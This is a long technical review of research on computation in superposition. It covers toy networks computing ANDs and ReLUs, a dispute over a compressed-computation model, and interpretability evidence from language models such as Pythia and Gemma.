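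They then trained a network with 100 inputs and 40 neurons, enough to serve only 20 inputs without sharing. The loss weighted each input 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the first 20 carried about 99% of the total weight. When inputs were active 30% of the time or more, every neuron served one input. At 3%, a few neurons each served many of the less important inputs, and at 0.1%, every neuron served many inputs.

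Elhage and colleagues worked out how one of these networks limits interference. A shared neuron computes ReLU(2x − y/2) and feeds the output for x with weight 1/2 and the output for y with weight 2. It handles positive x and negative y, but a positive x also adds a large false signal to the output for y. An inhibiting neuron fires when x is positive and lowers the output for y, with a weight of −5 in the table. Each output then passes through a ReLU.

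| Inputs | Shared neuron | Output for x | Output for y without inhibition | Output for y with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| x = 0, y = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, y = −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 |

Inhibition turns the false 4 into a negative total, which the output ReLU replaces with 0. The output for y is badly wrong only when both inputs are active, which is rare because the inputs are sparse. This pattern explains most of the sharing in the network studied, though not every weight.

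The task is an easy one, because each output depends on a single input. An AND has to combine two.

### Training on every pair

Newgas trained networks on U-AND itself. Each network received m = 100 yes/no inputs on separate lines, with exactly s of them active. It had one layer of n ReLU neurons, followed by a separate weighted sum for each output. The standard setting was n = 1,000 and s = 3, and other runs used 20 to 10,000 neurons and up to 50 active inputs.

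With three active inputs, only 3 of the 4,950 ANDs are true. Of the other pairs, 291 have one active member and 4,656 have none. A network that always outputs 0 would have a mean squared error of only 0.0006, so a network can get a low ordinary loss without computing any ANDs. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that the three kinds of pair count equally, reasoning that the output layer stands in for a larger network that needs many of the ANDs. Newgas also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

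After training, each neuron had only two input weight values, one positive and one negative, distributed among the inputs apparently at random. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair x and y, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, according to the signs of their weights on x and y. The table gives their outputs when no other input is active and the bias is 0.05.

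| Weights for x and y | Share of neurons | Sign in the readout | Neither active | Only x | Only y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | + | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | − | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | − | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | + | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed total | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The AND equals 4 times the signed sum of the class averages. Training produced almost the same sign-based readout that Hänni and colleagues use for an untrained layer.

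Other active inputs add noise to every neuron. The two weight values average close to zero (0.0125), so this noise pushes a neuron up about as much as down. All four classes also receive the same noise on average, so it cancels in the signed total unless both x and y are active.

### Why the learned circuit is dense

Every neuron in the learned circuit responds to every input and contributes to every AND, whereas each neuron in the random-subset design ignores most inputs. A rough calculation compares the two for 1,000 neurons and three active inputs, using the typical weights above. The number in brackets is the spread across pairs.

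| Members of the pair that are active | Correct AND | Learned circuit | Random subsets, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1.00 (0.02) | 1.10 (0.09) |
| one | 0 | 0.00 (0.06) | 0.20 (0.13) |
| neither | 0 | 0.00 (0.11) | 0.03 (0.05) |

The learned circuit is more accurate when at least one member of a pair is active, and the random subsets are more accurate when neither is. Newgas's loss weights the three cases (neither, one or both active) equally, which favours the learned circuit. Its squared error is less than half that of the random subsets, even after their readouts are rescaled. A network trained mainly to avoid false alarms among inactive pairs might do better with sparse connections.

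Newgas estimates that the variance of the learned dense circuit's readouts is of order s²/n, so the typical error is about s/√n. For random subsets with the connection probability from the proof, the variance is of order s/(√n·log²m). By this comparison, the dense circuit has lower variance when s is below √n/log²m, which holds when layers are wide and few inputs are active.

This does not fully explain the experiment. With natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, and with three of 100 inputs active, the dense circuit should outperform the alternative only above about 4,000 neurons, but training produced it at much smaller widths. The derivation also relies on approximations, and Newgas did not check whether the measured losses follow the formula.

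Weight decay is probably part of the explanation, because the penalty is smaller when a computation is spread over many neurons with small weights than when it is concentrated in a few neurons with large ones. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give every AND its own neuron and compute it exactly, the network learned the dense circuit. So shared neurons don't prove that a network had too few neurons to compute each AND separately.

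Different training conditions can lead to sparser solutions. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network that learned a sparse binary code resembling the one in the proofs, though it was trained to output the ReLU of each input rather than ANDs.

The dense circuit also stops appearing when too many inputs are active. When about ten or more are active, especially with 100 neurons or fewer, some networks learned 0.4·(x + y), which gives 0.8 when both x and y are active and 0.4 when only one is. In others, the input weights stayed at their random starting values and only the readouts changed during training.

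When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readouts, the loss was worse by only a constant factor. The two-valued pattern became less distinct when the number of active inputs varied, and Newgas doesn't expect it to appear as cleanly outside toy models.

The exclusive or of x and y can also be read from this layer, but it takes considerably larger readout weights than x itself. The two are identical on data where y is always 0, so a probe fitted to detect x on such data could learn either one. Newgas expects a probe with a penalty on large weights to learn x.

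The experiment limited only the number of neurons. The standard network had 100,000 input weights and 10 million readout weights, since it computed each pair in both orders. The experiment therefore doesn't test Adler and Shavit's lower bounds on the number of parameters.

### Reading channels from the signs of weights

In Newgas's task every pair matters equally, so nothing in the task makes the input weights favour particular pairs. If the network needs to compute only a few ANDs, training can adapt the input weights to those pairs. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) tested whether such training produces the feature channels that Adler and Shavit had designed by hand.

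Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on formulas such as "(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR …". Each formula had eight ANDs and used every input once. The correct output depended only on whether at least one AND was true. They then examined the signs of the trained weights without running the network, an approach they call combinatorial interpretability.

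1. They kept only the hidden neurons with a positive weight into the output. These neurons supply evidence that the formula is true.
2. They placed the weight columns of paired inputs side by side. In every remaining neuron, the two columns were almost identical.
3. They took the neurons with positive weights for both inputs as the channel for that AND. These neurons also had negative biases, so one active input usually does not make them fire.

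In one network, the channel for x₃ AND x₁₁ was neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the channel for x₉ AND x₁₃ was neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 was in the channels of four different ANDs. When x₃ and x₄, which belong to different ANDs, are both active, only neurons 0 and 4 receive positive signals from both, compared with six neurons for x₃ and x₁₁.

Neurons with a negative weight into the output suppress this remaining false signal. Neuron 3 has positive weights for both x₃ and x₄, so it fires and pushes the output down. Its weights for the true pair, x₃ and x₁₁, have opposite signs and largely cancel. The inhibiting neurons in the absolute-value network have a similar effect.

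The pairing is clear enough to recover an unknown formula from the weights. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the input weights and matched each input with the one whose weight column correlated best with its own. Once a network had enough training data to learn its formula well, this method almost always recovered every pair.

The example does not involve computation in superposition, since sixteen neurons are enough to give each of the eight ANDs its own. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that training finds overlapping channels because there are many more ways to arrange them than to dedicate one neuron to each AND, but they say more evidence is needed.

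### How many clauses a network can learn

To find the limit, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons on formulas with 2 to 64 ANDs (clauses), each with four variables instead of two. At all three sizes, errors began when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. With the number of inputs fixed, the number of clauses a network could learn grew in proportion to its number of weights, at about one clause per 32 input weights.

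They explain the limit by counting positive weights. A neuron in a clause's channel needs positive weights for all four of the clause's variables. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of those neurons' input weights are positive. If all of a neuron's input weights were positive, it could not distinguish four variables of one clause from four variables of different clauses. Ignoring overlaps, these proportions leave room for about n·m/(16·m′) channel neurons per clause, where m′ is the number of clauses. Errors began when the average number of channel neurons per clause fell below about two. For n = m = m′ = 32, the formula gives two, almost exactly the average in the trained networks.

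Setting the formula equal to two gives a limit of m′ = n·m/32 clauses. This equals the number of neurons only because the networks had 32 inputs. With more inputs, the formula allows more clauses than neurons, but Adler and colleagues did not vary the number of inputs in these runs. The formula can't hold at every size, because with as many inputs as neurons it would eventually exceed the counting limit of order n²/log n. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these runs don't really reach superposition. They mention that networks can learn many more two-variable clauses, but give no figures.

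Adding outputs did not raise the limit. With 32 neurons, a network that computed two eight-clause formulas got both right on 97.3% of test inputs, and one that computed three got all three right on 95.1%. With four formulas, the number of clauses equalled the number of neurons, and the error rate was about a third.

Half the training inputs satisfied a clause and had up to two extra variables active. The other half had only three of a clause's four variables active, plus one to three extra variables. Adler and colleagues note that changing this distribution considerably affects the numbers of patterns but not the general trends.

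Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) found in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* that the number of neurons also matters when the number of weights is fixed. Their network with eight neurons and eight four-variable clauses was 78.7% accurate. They split each neuron into two, each reading half the inputs, and continued training with the same number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when each clause's inputs stayed together and to 88.7% when the split was random. Counting positive weights would predict no improvement, so it can't fully explain the limit. In networks with eight neurons, the benefit of splitting levelled off beyond about 16 clauses.

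### How channels form during training

Adler and colleagues found that in a network with 32 neurons and four clauses, most of the positive channel patterns formed within the first two passes through the data. The error was still high at that point and disappeared only after the neurons with negative output weights had developed their own patterns.

Some of the structure is already present by chance before training. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) found in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* that each clause's channel tended to form on neurons whose random starting weights were already close to the required sign pattern. Other promising starting points failed to develop into channels, mostly on neurons that already served many clauses, which suggests that interference determines which ones survive.

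This may explain why a small part of a network can sometimes replace the whole. In one example, Bebchuk and Shavit took a trained network with 97.8% accuracy, kept only the largest quarter of its first-layer weights, and reset those weights to their starting values. The reduced network was 85.6% accurate before retraining and 96.3% accurate afterwards. They caution that these results come from small networks that compute Boolean formulas and may not extend to larger models.

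### Mixed inputs and deeper networks

The method of reading signs depends on knowing which column of weights belongs to which feature. Adler and colleagues tested this by mixing the 16 inputs with a fixed 16 × 16 matrix before they reached the hidden layer. The trained weights then looked random, but multiplying them by the same matrix made the channels visible again.

Researchers don't know that matrix in advance for a language model. Adler and colleagues suggest estimating it with a sparse autoencoder, which would make the result only as reliable as the autoencoder's features. Their mixed inputs were also not in superposition, since they represented 16 features with 16 numbers.

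With a second computing layer, one must also work out which features the previous layer produced. Adler and colleagues propose recovering them from the weights one layer at a time, but have no general method. Their networks and Newgas's have only one layer that computes ANDs, so none of these networks has to use its own noisy results as inputs to further gates.

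## The dispute over the compressed computation toy model

A trained network can appear to share its neurons between many functions when it is really exploiting a quirk of its task. This happened with a small network meant as a test case. Between January 2025 and July 2026, one paper presented the network as computing more functions than it has neurons, a second traced its success to a flaw in the set-up, and a third changed the training and recovered the effect. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the researchers were largely correcting their own work.

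### One hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method for splitting weights into separate mechanisms. It has 100 inputs, each zero with probability 0.99 and otherwise random between −1 and 1. The network embeds input xᵢ in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along a fixed random unit vector eᵢ. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its result back, and output i is the stream's component along eᵢ. The target for output i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The stream carries xᵢ past the neurons unchanged, so the neurons seem to be needed only for adding the 100 ReLUs.

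The obvious baseline gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. ReLU(x)² averages 1/6 over an active input's range, so ignoring half the inputs gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network did better, at about 0.06, and it treated all 100 inputs alike. It was still not very accurate. For an input of 1, it returned about 1.6 instead of 2, so the neurons supplied only about 0.6 of the missing 1.

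Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. They could not settle the matter, so they chose the separate name "compressed computation" to avoid confusion.

### The linear term hidden in the target

The 100 directions are random, so they overlap slightly. Reading the stream along eᵢ therefore returns more than xᵢ, even before the neurons do anything:

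output i = xᵢ + Σ(eᵢ·eⱼ)xⱼ + (neurons' contribution), summing over all j other than i.

Setting this equal to the target xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) and solving for the neurons' contribution gives

neurons' contribution = ReLU(xᵢ) − Σ(eᵢ·eⱼ)xⱼ.

The neurons' real task is therefore to compute y = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix with zeros on its diagonal and −eᵢ·eⱼ everywhere else. A typical overlap in 1,000 dimensions is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. If e₁ and e₂ overlap by 0.03 and only input 2 is active, with value 1, the stream adds an unwanted 0.03 to output 1, and the neurons must supply −0.03 to cancel it. Each active input requires 99 of these small corrections.

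Braun and colleagues had found that the neurons contributed more noise to the outputs than this interference did, but that could not show whether the interference had changed the task. Later in 2025, Bhagat and colleagues worked out the equivalence and trained plain one-layer networks on y = ReLU(x) + Mx, in which they controlled M. According to Shi and colleagues, the advantage over the baseline disappeared at M = 0, and also when Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M and then continued training it without M.

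They also varied the typical size of M's entries from 0 to 0.08. The loss first fell almost in proportion to that size, and the advantage peaked near 0.03 before shrinking. The original network is almost exactly at this peak. Braun and colleagues write that they chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline there, so they may have unknowingly selected a helpful amount of interference.

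Bhagat and colleagues found where the neurons' weights pointed, but not the complete mechanism. M is symmetric, so it has 100 perpendicular eigenvectors, directions along which it only rescales a vector. About half have positive eigenvalues and the rest have negative ones. The neurons' input and output weights lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The group tested this by building weights without training. They split a matrix derived from M into two factors, one with no negative entries, which suits a layer that feeds a ReLU. These weights also beat the baseline, but over a narrower range of sizes and with a higher loss than the trained network. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

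### Why squared error cannot reward sharing here

The most important point on those curves, M = 0, can be calculated directly, so it does not depend on the number of runs. Each hidden neuron adds a multiple of its own output weights to the 100 outputs, so the result is always a mixture of 50 fixed patterns, which span at most 50 of the 100 output dimensions. At M = 0, an input that activates only feature j, with a positive value v, has a target of v in position j and zeros elsewhere. Averaged over the 100 features, at least half of the target's squared length lies outside any 50-dimensional space. The average squared error is therefore at least v²/2, which is exactly the baseline's error from dropping half the features.

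No network with 50 hidden neurons can beat the baseline on such inputs. If features are active independently with a probability of 0.02, so that several are often active together, the possible gain is still below 1%. The original network's loss advantage therefore had to come from M.

The same calculation shows how M helps. The hidden term reinforces the ReLU part of the target along directions that M rescales by a positive factor, and partly cancels it along the others. This makes the target larger in some directions than in others, so a network that fits the 50 largest leaves less of the target unfitted. For overlaps of the original size, the lowest possible loss on inputs with one active feature drops from 0.083 to about 0.057, close to the 0.06 that the trained network reached. A network at this minimum would supply about 0.63 of each ReLU, compared with the observed 0.6. The calculation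 also predicts the shape of the curve. A small M lowers the loss in proportion to its size, but when M is large, the part that the 50 neurons cannot fit adds more loss than the rest removes.

So the original network is best understood as fitting the easier half of a partly linear target, which is consistent with Braun and colleagues' suspicion that sparsity mattered less than it should.

### Changing the exponent

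In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and trained mainly on the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square. The fourth power penalizes one large error much more than many small ones. They also raised the probability that an input is active to 0.02 and gave each input its own line, because restoring the random directions made no difference to the solution.

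They measured how unevenly a network spreads its error by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. A network that computes half the features perfectly and ignores the rest scores 1. Training on squared error gave a score of 0.999. Raising the exponent in the loss to 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 gave scores between 0.028 and 0.046, and the score varied by at most 0.003 across random starting points.

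A short calculation explains why the change happens just above 2. Suppose a network returns a fraction a of every active feature to the correct output. With 100 features and 50 neurons, it must also leak part of each input into the wrong outputs, and the squares of those leaks add up to at least a² times the square of the input. The table compares three designs for a single active input of value 1, assuming that the two sharing networks spread their leakage evenly.

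| Design | Correct output | Size of each of the 99 wrong outputs | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve 50 features, drop 50 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share evenly, a = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Share evenly, a = 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.006 |

Under squared error, the best sharing network only matches the baseline. The baseline probably does better once several inputs are active, since a negative input can then switch off neurons needed for another feature. With any error exponent above 2, the best sharing network does better than the baseline, and with an exponent of 4 it does much better.

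The value a = 0.82 minimises the total fourth-power error, (1 − a)⁴ + a⁴/99. The trained network returned an average of 0.81 of each active feature. This close agreement is partly luck, because the network's leakage is less even than the formula assumes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this attenuation a response to interference. Shrinking every output reduces the false signals in the many inactive outputs but adds a modest error to the active one.

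The table also implies that, by total squared error, a network that returns 0.81 of each feature is at least 38% worse than the baseline, which drops half of them. The published comparison of squared error per feature shows a much lower error for the new network than for the baseline, but it appears to count only the error in a feature's own output while that feature is active, so it leaves out the leakage. Whether the network computes 100 functions better than the baseline therefore depends on whether one prefers many small errors or a few total failures. For most purposes small errors seem preferable, because a later threshold can remove a false output of 0.08 but nothing can restore a dropped feature.

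### The code the network learned

The input weights of the fourth-power network fall into two groups, large positive values of about 0.34 and small negative ones of about −0.02. The neurons with large weights for a feature form its codeword. Every feature uses 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two codewords share about 0.6 neurons on average.

When a single feature is active and positive, the neurons in its codeword fire, while all the others receive a slightly negative total input and stay at zero. Each output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The output weights are almost proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them in the least-squares sense. Because codewords overlap little, each output depends on roughly the neurons that encode its feature.

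Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a swap test to check whether the codeword identifies the feature. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, they placed the activations that feature i produces on the neurons of feature j's codeword. The largest output was always the one for feature j. The choice of neurons, rather than the exact activation values, therefore determines which feature has the largest output.

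They then rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons inside a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and one overall scale for the readout. They also tried codewords of their own design, each with five neurons. Some designs were "balanced", meaning that every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, and in others they chose the neurons at random. The table gives each network's fourth-power loss as a multiple of the trained network's.

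| Network | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Balanced codewords with overlaps reduced, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Learned codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random codewords with overlaps reduced, three numbers | 1.36 |
| Balanced codewords, three numbers | 1.67 |
| Random codewords, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Serve 50 features, add a constant to the other outputs | 26 |
| Serve 50 features, drop the rest | 28 |
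| Network with random weights | 56 |

The three numbers do not fully describe the network, because the codewords must also be specified. Choosing 5 of 50 neurons takes about 21 bits, so 100 codewords take roughly 2,100 bits. However, the designed codes show that almost any list of short codewords with small overlaps works. Reverse-engineering this network therefore means finding the three numbers and a rule for making codewords, while the particular list that training produced matters little.

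About 12% of the loss remains unexplained. The large weights differ, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons in more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation, but the best weights still vary when every neuron is in the same number of codewords. The readout also differs slightly from an exact pseudoinverse. Letting the weights within the learned codewords vary individually lowers the relative loss to 1.05. Using the trained readout with the three-number input weights lowers it to 1.06.

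### A network that identifies active inputs

Gibson independently found a very similar code in 2026 with a different task and loss. In *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, a one-layer ReLU network receives several items, each with a random positive strength, from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. It must give every active item the same probability and all other items zero, regardless of strength. The loss measures the gap between the network's probabilities and the correct ones.

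The design Gibson worked out by hand marks an item as active only when all its neurons are on. The trained weights have the same pattern. They fall into two well-separated groups, which give each item a seemingly random set of neurons. For each item, the large weights into the hidden layer exactly match the large weights out of it. On the examples Gibson inspected, the hidden layer reduced the widely varying totals on the active items' neurons to a narrow range, as the design requires.

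The errors also match the design. On most inputs, nearly all the probability went to the correct items, in almost equal shares. On a small, clearly separate group of inputs, an extra item also received a full share. In the case Gibson examined, the extra item's neurons all belonged to the combined set of the active items' neurons. Items with all but one of their neurons in that set received a small share. Among the sets of items he tested, no item received a sizeable share unless the active items covered its whole code.

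Here, the codes of different items should generally overlap little, but it helps if the items active on a given input happen to share neurons, because their combined set of neurons is then smaller and covers fewer other codes. In the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, by contrast, two active features that share a neuron distort each other's values.

Gibson calls his mechanistic account incomplete. It explains why false reports are rare, but it predicts that shares among the correct items will be less equal than they are in the network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list nearly the same unresolved problems in their own work: uneven weights within a code, a readout that departs from the simple formula, and a trained network that outperforms every designed one.

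### Settled and unsettled

Experiments and the dimension count have settled that the original network owed its advantage to M. It is also well established that a 50-neuron layer can learn to approximate 100 ReLUs at once, with every neuron shared, if the loss penalizes large errors heavily enough. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe networks like theirs and Gibson's as the first to learn computation in superposition through training. This claim is too strong, given the absolute-value network of 2022 and Newgas's networks trained on ANDs.

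Those earlier networks also show that squared error does not always prevent sharing. The absolute-value network used a squared-error loss, but the dimension count doesn't apply because each output passed through a ReLU. Newgas's reweighted loss heavily penalized a missed AND. In Gibson's network, the step that turns scores into probabilities makes small leaks harmless. Sharing seems to appear when the loss or the output stage tolerates small errors and missing a feature raises the loss a lot. Language models are trained on probabilities, as Gibson's network was, but their inner layers have no loss of their own, and it is unclear how well the later layers tolerate small errors. Shi and colleagues conclude only that task, architecture and loss must be studied together.

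Both networks have only one hidden layer, so the effect of depth is untested. If three layers each passed on 0.81 of a value, only 0.53 would remain, and scaling the values back up would increase the leakage by the same factor. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ask whether deeper versions would develop something like the error correction layers of Hänni and colleagues. The resemblance to that work lies in the sparse codewords, but its guarantees do not carry over because they concern yes/no inputs.

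In the main experiment each input also has its own dimension, so it belongs to the easier of the two cases called computation in superposition. Two variants come closer to the harder case. One compressed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions before they reached the 50 neurons, and the unevenness of the error rose from 0.03 to 0.20, still far below the score of 1 for a network that drops half its features. The other had 1,000 inputs in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, and scored 0.06. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only this score for the two variants and did not look for codewords, so they call the results indications. All these networks compute two functions per neuron, compared with about fifty in the random-subset example.

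## Evidence from trained language models

In the toy networks, researchers chose the functions and could check each one. In a language model, they first have to find a function the model computes and then work out which neurons compute it. To make a convincing case for computation in superposition, they must show that the function is nonlinear and not already readable from the layer's input, that later layers use the result, and that the group of neurons computing it computes more functions than it has neurons. Each study of real models provides part of this evidence.

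### Readable and used

Researchers usually look for a feature with a probe. Finding the AND of two features this way is weak evidence by itself that the model learned to compute it, because a probe can also read the AND of any pair of features from a network with random weights.

How much this matters depends on how many features are active. With only three, a probe on a random layer of 10,000 neurons would almost always be right. With 50, which is plausible for a language model, the noise in the sign-based readout is about 1.4 times the signal, by a rough estimate. This noise comes from other features changing between inputs. If all the prompts follow one template, most of those features stay the same and the probe can subtract their effect, so probes fitted to templated prompts are the easiest to mislead.

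One check on a probe's result is to fit the same probe to a randomly initialised copy of the model. A stronger check is to intervene on the model by ablating a neuron (replacing its output with zero or its average), adding a feature's direction to the activations, or editing the weights so that no layer can write that direction. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. They are also cautious about sparse autoencoders, citing a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

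### Neurons that detect compound words

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Social security" is two tokens, but its meaning differs from that of either word alone, so recognising it takes an AND of the current token and the previous one. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that do this in Pythia, a family of open language models. For each of 21 compound words, they trained probes restricted to a few neurons to distinguish the compound from phrases that shared only one of its words.

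For every compound, they found many single neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If each word had a hundred other partners, a neuron with random weights would respond most strongly to the right pair about once in 10,000 cases, so a layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia, which has 8,192 neurons, would contain about one such neuron by chance.

The neurons are much less specific on ordinary text. One neuron in the smallest model fires on "prime factors" and on the beginning of "International Covenant", among many other phrases. Three neurons in one layer respond to "social security", and each responds to unrelated phrases too. Those phrases mostly differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

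Phrase detection suits superposition because only one pair of tokens can end at a given position, so no two of the features can be active at once. Gurnee and colleagues describe an idealised way to pack any number of such features into two dimensions. Suppose 100 features point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and one neuron points along each. A neuron's own feature gives it an input of 1, and the neighbouring features give it 0.998. To output 1 for its own feature and 0 for its neighbours, the neuron needs a weight of about 507 and a bias of about −506. Large weights with large negative biases are therefore a sign of this kind of packing, and Gurnee and colleagues found them mostly in the first quarter of Pythia's layers.

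The evidence for these neurons rests mainly on weight statistics and on how well the neurons' activations separate phrases, which is weaker evidence than an ablation would give. Gurnee and colleagues did ablate another group, neurons that seem to have a single meaning, such as "this text is in French". Fixing one French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. The study's clearest evidence that a model uses particular neurons therefore concerns neurons that appear not to be shared between features. The study covers 21 compounds and doesn't count the functions a layer computes. Its conclusion that a layer detects more phrases than it has neurons is inferred from the variety of phrases that activate each neuron.

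### Attempts to reverse-engineer fact lookup

Looking up a fact about a person also involves computing an AND of their first and last names. In 2023 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

The team first removed the parts of the model that this lookup didn't need. The reduced model adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the last name, passes the sum through five MLP layers (layers 2 to 6) and reads off a score for each sport. It still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The five layers must do something nonlinear, because a single neuron that takes the sum as input can't fire for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also firing for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

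The team tested two hypotheses. In the first, which they call single-step detokenization, individual neurons each compute the AND for many athletes and output everything the model has stored about them. Each athlete also has many such neurons, much as in the random-subset design. In the second, "hash and lookup", the early layers turn each full name into a nearly random vector that overlaps little with the vectors for other names, and later layers map these vectors to sports.

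To measure how much of an AND a neuron carries, they used what they call the non-linear excess:

average(both names match) − average(only the first matches) − average(only the last matches) + average(neither matches).

The excess is 0 for any weighted sum of the two names, 1 for an AND and −1 for an OR. Comparing the excess before and after a neuron's activation function shows how much of the AND the neuron itself computes.

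| Hypothesis and prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single step: layers 2 to 6 work in parallel | Replace the signal from one layer to another with its average | Performance fell clearly, most of all for signals from layer 2 |
| Single step: the same neurons serve every fact about a person | Ablate each neuron and compare the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan | Almost no correlation, except between two facts whose answers are years |
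| Single step: neurons that feed the answer compute the AND themselves | Compare the non-linear excess before and after the activation function | The activation function supplied only about 23% of the excess (median) |
| Hashing: early layers contain no information about the sport | Fit a probe for the sport after each layer | Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
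| Hashing: early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Compare the size of the layers' outputs | Outputs were larger for known names |
| Hashing: early layers break the additive structure of names | Compare outputs for real and recombined names | Most layers went 60 to 70% of the way |

The first hypothesis failed all three of its tests. The signal replacement is the weakest test, since it would also do damage if layer 2 transformed every name in the same fixed way and later layers relied on that transformation. The strict form of the second hypothesis failed too. A looser form, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also contain some information about the sport, fits the results, but the team found it very hard to test. In one experiment, the team tried to remove from each athlete's vector everything it shared with the other athletes, and a neuron could still pick out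 baseball players better than chance. The team first saw this as evidence for lookup, but then realised that noise in the vectors could let some shared information survive the removal.

That neuron, in layer 5, was the clearest single component they found. It separates baseball players from the others with a score of 89% (guessing gives 50%), and replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It partly amplifies information that earlier layers have already computed. When the team removed the directions that carry this information from its input weights, the score fell only to 83%, so it also does some of the lookup itself. On ordinary text it fires for cricket, for the "External" in "External Links" and for the "goal" in "goalkeeping".

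The team thought they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. They think this is mainly because memorised facts have no structure to discover, so training can fit the lookup table in countless dense ways, and the intermediate steps need not mean anything. After six or seven person-months, they recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns names into attributes.

The ablations are good evidence that the model uses a nonlinear computation distributed over several layers. They are weaker evidence for superposition, because the five layers have about 50,000 neurons and the task has only 1,500 facts. The team guesses that the model stores more than 50,000 facts overall, which seems likely, but the experiment's results don't depend on this guess.

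Lookup of this kind may be only part of how models recall facts. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that recall combines several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the correct answer's score add up. Adding scores can sometimes replace an AND, so the number of facts a model recalls is not a count of the ANDs it computes.

### Features that mark known names

Better evidence of use comes from a feature that summarizes the result of a lookup. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) studied how Google's Gemma 2 models distinguish entities they have information about from those they don't, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

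They then searched published sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other across all four types, and found one for each group. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The names in each pair share most of their parts, so the features depend on how the parts are combined. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers.

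Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by changing them in the chat version of Gemma, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities. In the two-billion-parameter model, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. For comparison, they added ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. The effects of the entity directions were smaller in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

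The added directions were about twice as long as the activation vector itself, so steering may push the model into states that never occur normally. Editing the weights so that no layer can write the unknown-entity direction avoids this problem. When Ferrando and colleagues did this, refusals fell sharply, which is strong evidence that the unmodified model relies on that direction. They also found that the direction works partly by reducing how much some units of the attention layers, called heads, attend to the entity. These heads normally copy the entity's attributes to the end of the question.

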